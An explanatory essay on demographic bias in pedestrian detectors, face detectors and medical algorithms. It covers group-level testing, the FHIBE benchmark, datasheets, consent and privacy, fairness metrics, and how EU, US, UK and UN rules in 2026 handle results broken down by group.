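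Changing the label can do more than collecting new records, and for less money. The hospital that used cost to find sick patients already had their diagnoses. When the software's manufacturer tried a label that included health, the excess illness among Black patients with the same scores as white patients fell by 84 percent. Replacing a sensor is more expensive, because every device in use keeps the old fault until somebody buys a new one. But of these remedies, only a new sensor can recover a missing signal, as the laser oximeter appeared to do in its pilot study.

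### Testing the people an average hides

Testing by group repairs nothing by itself, but without it developers may not know that there is anything to repair. The difficulty is finding enough people. If a detector misses a share p of a group, and the test includes n separate people from that group, the margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

To measure a miss rate of 10 percent to within 3 points, a developer needs to test about 385 people. If wheelchair users are 0.5 percent of the people on a street, ordinary filming would have to record about 77,000 people to include 385 of them. Recruiting 385 wheelchair users directly is much less work, though the developer then has to make sure the test also covers darkness, distance and parked cars.

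Sony AI, a research arm of the electronics company, recruited people in this way for a general test of computer vision. Its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, or FHIBE, appeared in *Nature* in November 2025. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) points out that developers have usually built large image collections by copying pictures from the web, mostly without getting consent from the people in them or paying them. For FHIBE, data-collection companies recruited people who agreed to the use of their pictures, were paid and can later withdraw. The benchmark contains more than 10,000 images of nearly 2,000 people from over 80 countries and territories.

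The participants described themselves, so nobody had to guess their ancestry from a photograph. The dataset also records the conditions of each picture, including the camera's hardware and software, the lighting and the distance from the camera (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*). With these labels, a tester can check whether a detector does worse on one group than another at the same distance and in the same light. The studies of children and pedestrian detection did not make this comparison.

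FHIBE's extra labels helped explain why some models were less accurate for people who use the pronouns "she/her". The researchers traced the gap partly to a greater variety of hairstyles in this group. This suggests collecting pictures of more hairstyles, whereas a developer who knew only that the model did worse on women might have collected more pictures of women in general. The researchers also asked vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, neutral questions such as what job a person did. The models sometimes answered with stereotypes, such as describing the person as a drug dealer or a sex worker, and did so more often for some groups than for others. More accurate detection would not prevent these answers, because the models had already detected the person.

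Engadget's *Sony has a new benchmark for ethical AI* reported that no current dataset had fully passed. The comparison was between datasets, so it doesn't show that every AI model failed. According to Nature Asia, the researchers compared FHIBE, Sony AI's dataset, with 27 others and found that it set a higher standard for diversity and consent. This is unsurprising, since Sony AI chose the standard and built FHIBE to meet it, but the standard seems a good one.

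Two thousand people from 80 countries is an average of 25 per country, with about five pictures each. That is enough to compare broad groups but not small ones. If a detector found all 20 participants from one group, its true miss rate for that group could still be as high as 14 percent. Even at this size, the project took three years, according to Sony AI's *The FHIBE Team* (2025), and its makers acknowledge that it was difficult and expensive. People who agree to be photographed also tend to be easier to see than a pedestrian half hidden by a van. A carmaker could apply the same method on a closed track by paying people with wheelchairs, canes and walking frames to cross in front of its sensors while the cars stand still or a safety driver keeps the cars well away from them.

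### Writing down the choices

Hutiri and Hoag's document is a datasheet, a written account of how and why someone made a dataset. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in 2018. Its questions cover the purpose of the dataset, who appears in it, how the makers collected and cleaned the data, and what it should not be used for.

A datasheet makes some omissions easy to find. Moussi and colleagues explain that their annotator could mark a face as "undetermined" or as "other", which was for people such as Native Americans who fit none of the four ethnic categories. They kept an image only if every face in it had a definite label. Readers can therefore tell that the dataset won't show how well a detector finds Native Americans. Without the written rule, a user might have taken "all groups" in the results to mean everybody.

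Documenting a dataset's gaps, however, has a weak record of fixing them. The nuScenes team openly explained why its benchmark ignores wheelchairs, and the benchmark still ignores them. A written rule helps when someone who can change it reads it and has a reason to care. Buyers could give developers that reason by refusing any detector whose maker can't say how often it misses wheelchair users.

### Can including people harm them?

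Some people would prefer that machines recognised them less well. Software has to find a face before it can identify the person, so a face detector that misses fewer Black faces can also help the police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely. Collecting the data can also exploit people. In 2019 the New York Daily News reported that contractors gathering faces for Google, which wanted its phones to recognise darker skin, had sought out homeless Black people in Atlanta and misled some of them about what they were agreeing to. Google suspended the work.

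Consent and payment address objections to how data is collected but not to how it is used, because a better detector will also find people who never agreed to appear in a dataset. A car needs to detect a person ahead and predict where that person is going, but it doesn't need to identify them. Developers can therefore blur faces before storing the footage, provided the blurring doesn't change what the detector learns. Blurring protects people in ordinary cases but fails in the cases that matter most here, those of people who move in unusual ways. In a small town, a man who pushes his wheelchair backwards with his feet is recognisable from his movement alone. The rarer someone's way of moving, the more a detector needs the example and the harder it is to disguise whose it is. For people like him, there seems to be no substitute for asking for permission.

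Group labels are crude as well as sensitive. One annotator chose all the labels in *WIDER-FAIR*, using four ethnic categories and two sexes. *WIDER-FAIR* uses ethnicity rather than skin tone because lighting can make the same person look lighter or darker from one picture to the next, and because European law refers to ethnic origin. But a camera responds to the light that reaches it, so apparent skin tone may be closer to the cause of a missed face than the recorded ethnicity is.

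Crude labels can still reveal a gap in error rates between groups, though random labeling mistakes usually make the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose 30 of 1,000 pedestrians are children, a detector misses 44 percent of children and 24 percent of adults, and annotators wrongly mark 2 percent of the adults as children. About 19 adults are then counted with the 30 children, and the apparent gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. A gap found with poor labels is therefore probably real, unless the mistakes are concentrated among the pedestrians who are hardest to see. Finding no gap is much weaker evidence, because labeling mistakes may have hidden one.

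The labels are sensitive partly for legal reasons. European data protection law restricts the use of certain information, such as ethnicity and health, and a label saying that an identifiable person uses a wheelchair could well count as health information. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, lets developers use such data to find and correct bias, but only when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Developers must restrict access to the data, may not pass the data to others, and must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. The European Commission had proposed a looser test. The EU's data protection bodies asked lawmakers to allow the use of such data only when strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review (2026), and the final text includes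 that limit.

The duty to delete protects people whose ethnicity or illness is recorded in a company's files, but it also makes tests harder to repeat. A developer who corrects a gap, deletes the labels and then updates the software may need to collect the labels again to check whether the gap has returned. A benchmark whose participants have given explicit consent has a separate legal basis and may avoid this problem. Age and sex are not on the law's list of specially protected data, so that protection does not stop a carmaker from testing whether its detector misses children, the best-documented gap in pedestrian detection.

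### Making the numbers equal by doing worse

*WIDER-FAIR* contains a neat example of how a fairness measure can reward the wrong change. It measures inequality between K groups as the spread of their detection rates around the average:

disparity = √((1/K) × Σ(R_g − R̄)²),

where R_g is the share of group g's faces that the detector finds and R̄ is the mean of those shares. With two groups, this is simply half the difference between them. The detector trained on both sexes found 76.0 percent of women's faces and 73.0 percent of men's, a disparity of 1.5 points. When Moussi and colleagues removed women from the training images, it found 74.5 percent of women's faces and 73.1 percent of men's, and the disparity fell to 0.7.

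By that measure, the detector became about twice as fair. Among 1,000 women and 1,000 men, it found 15 fewer women and one more man. Philosophers call this levelling down, and few people would want a braking system to work this way. The researchers noticed the problem and did not recommend leaving women out.

The remedy is to check each group's error as well as the difference between groups. A regulator could set a maximum miss rate for every group, which makers could not meet by making the detector worse for the group it serves best. But if the limit were 10 percent, a detector that missed 1 percent of adults and 9 percent of children would pass, and its maker would have no legal reason to improve it for children. Requiring makers to publish both figures would at least let buyers and parents object. None of this rules out accepting a small loss for one group in return for a large gain for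 another, as worst-group training often does, but the losses in the face experiment brought no one a worthwhile gain.

### Decisions that better data can't justify

A more basic objection is that some decisions should not be automated, however good the data. If the Israeli military had correctly labelled every civil defence worker in Gaza as a civilian, Lavender would presumably have marked fewer people by mistake. But that would not settle whether an army should choose whom to kill from a ranked list, or how many bystanders it may kill along with each target. Critics can reasonably fear that a favourable audit by group would make using such a system easier to defend.

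The usual reply is that people also make these decisions badly, which is a stronger argument for automating emergency braking than for automating military targeting. Emergency braking has to happen in a fraction of a second, human drivers are often too slow, and hardly anyone disputes that the car should try not to hit the pedestrian. Waiting to automate it until the system missed pedestrians in every group at the same rate would probably lead to more deaths in every group. In targeting, a person often has time to examine the evidence, and people disagree about the purpose as well as the errors. Good data on errors can also help a system's opponents. If an army had to publish how many civilians its software marked as fighters, that figure might be the best available reason to stop using the software.

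### What the law required in late 2026

None of the main rules on vehicles or medical software required a developer to publish its miss rates for children, wheelchair users or people with dark skin.

| Rule | What it covers | Does it require results by group? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI, including many medical devices, but cars only indirectly | Yes, in technical documentation, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
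| UN rules on automated driving | Cars that drive themselves | No general requirement |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Self-driving vehicles in Great Britain | Not in the Act itself |
| US braking standard FMVSS 127 | Automatic emergency braking in new light vehicles | No, but it tests both an adult and a child figure |
| US health rule under Section 1557 | Hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funding | No |

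The European Commission's *Article 10* sets out the EU AI Act's requirements for the data behind high-risk systems. Developers must examine their data for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, take measures against any they find, and identify gaps. Their datasets must be sufficiently representative of the people the system is meant for and suit the place where it will operate. Developers must also consider their assumptions about what their data measure. A developer who used cost to stand for illness would have to examine that assumption, which would have helped in the American hospital.

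Article 10 doesn't require error rates by group, but other parts of the Act do. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions that accompany a system to give its performance for specific groups "when appropriate". Without that qualification, the European Commission's *Annex 4* requires the technical documentation to give accuracy for the specific people or groups on whom the system is intended to be used. But the documentation is for regulators, not the public, and the Act doesn't specify which groups a developer has to consider. A developer who reported results for men and women but not for wheelchair users might claim to have complied.

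The July amendments also postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) attributes the first delay mainly to the late arrival of the technical standards companies would use to show compliance. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their makers change the design significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For medical devices and some other products, the Commission can also limit Article 10 where existing product law gives equal protection.

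Cars are mostly outside these provisions. The Act leaves them under their own safety laws, so Article 10 does not apply to them directly. The European Union says those laws will incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course" but gives no date. On a plain reading, the permission to use sensitive data to find bias doesn't extend to high-risk systems in cars either. If so, the Act would not require a European carmaker to test its detector by ethnicity or give it permission to use the data, and a carmaker that wanted to run the test would probably have to rely on consent. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not cover a targeting system.

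American law addresses medical algorithms through its rules against discrimination. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, sex, age or disability, among other grounds, in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services applies this ban to software that supports decisions about patients. Hospitals and insurers must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use these characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate.

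That duty suits the old kidney equation, which had a multiplier for Black patients, but it suits the care-management software poorly because that software did not use race. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such software, but a hospital that checked only for race among the inputs would miss it. The rule does not require anyone to compare how ill Black and White patients are at the same score.

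### Driving rules built on the average road user

In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must have their safety management system audited, show using simulations, track tests and road tests that their cars pose no unreasonable risk, and monitor the cars continuously once they are in use. The rules come in two texts because countries belong to two different agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 applies to countries that approve vehicles before sale under common rules, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 takes effect through each country's own procedures. The United States falls under the second, and its regulator, NHTSA, asked for public comments on a draft in *Proposal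 for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

The rules rely less on fixed tests than on a safety case, a structured argument by the manufacturer that its system is safe. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafters chose this over strict pass-or-fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a draft without explicit performance figures. A good argument for this choice is that carmakers may design too narrowly for a fixed test, as Kidd and Spivey warned. A regulator examining a safety case can ask about wheelchair users, reflective clothing or anything else the manufacturer has overlooked.

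But the regulator has to think to ask. A comparison with a competent driver averages over everyone on the road, so it can miss risks to small groups, just as Waymo's crash counts can. Requiring every safety case to include miss rates for a short list of groups would partly fix this without dictating how a car should drive. The requirement could be added in a later round of amendments. GlobalAutoRegs lists at least two more, with final proposals due by January 2029. Passengers may get attention sooner, since "equitable occupant protection" is on the agenda of the UN's group on crash safety for its meeting of 7 to 11 December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

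Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar standard. Ministers must issue a statement of safety principles, framed so that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and roads become safer overall. The principles could require results broken down by group, but the Act doesn't oblige ministers to include that requirement. Germany's ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics doesn't require such results either, since it doesn't cover detection.

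The American braking standard, FMVSS 127, relies on fixed tests, unlike the UN's approach. As issued in 2024, it requires new cars and light trucks to brake automatically for pedestrians from September 2029. In the pedestrian tests, the car must stop without touching a figure representing either an adult or a child who runs out from behind parked cars. A manufacturer can't make up for failing the child test by doing better on the adult one, so the standard protects children better than one based on any average would.

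However, the standard uses the child dummy only in daylight tests and the adult dummy in the dark, although the research detectors missed children most often at night. None of the dummies sits in a wheelchair, carries a cane or wears reflective strips. A car could pass every test and still fail to brake for a child on an unlit road.
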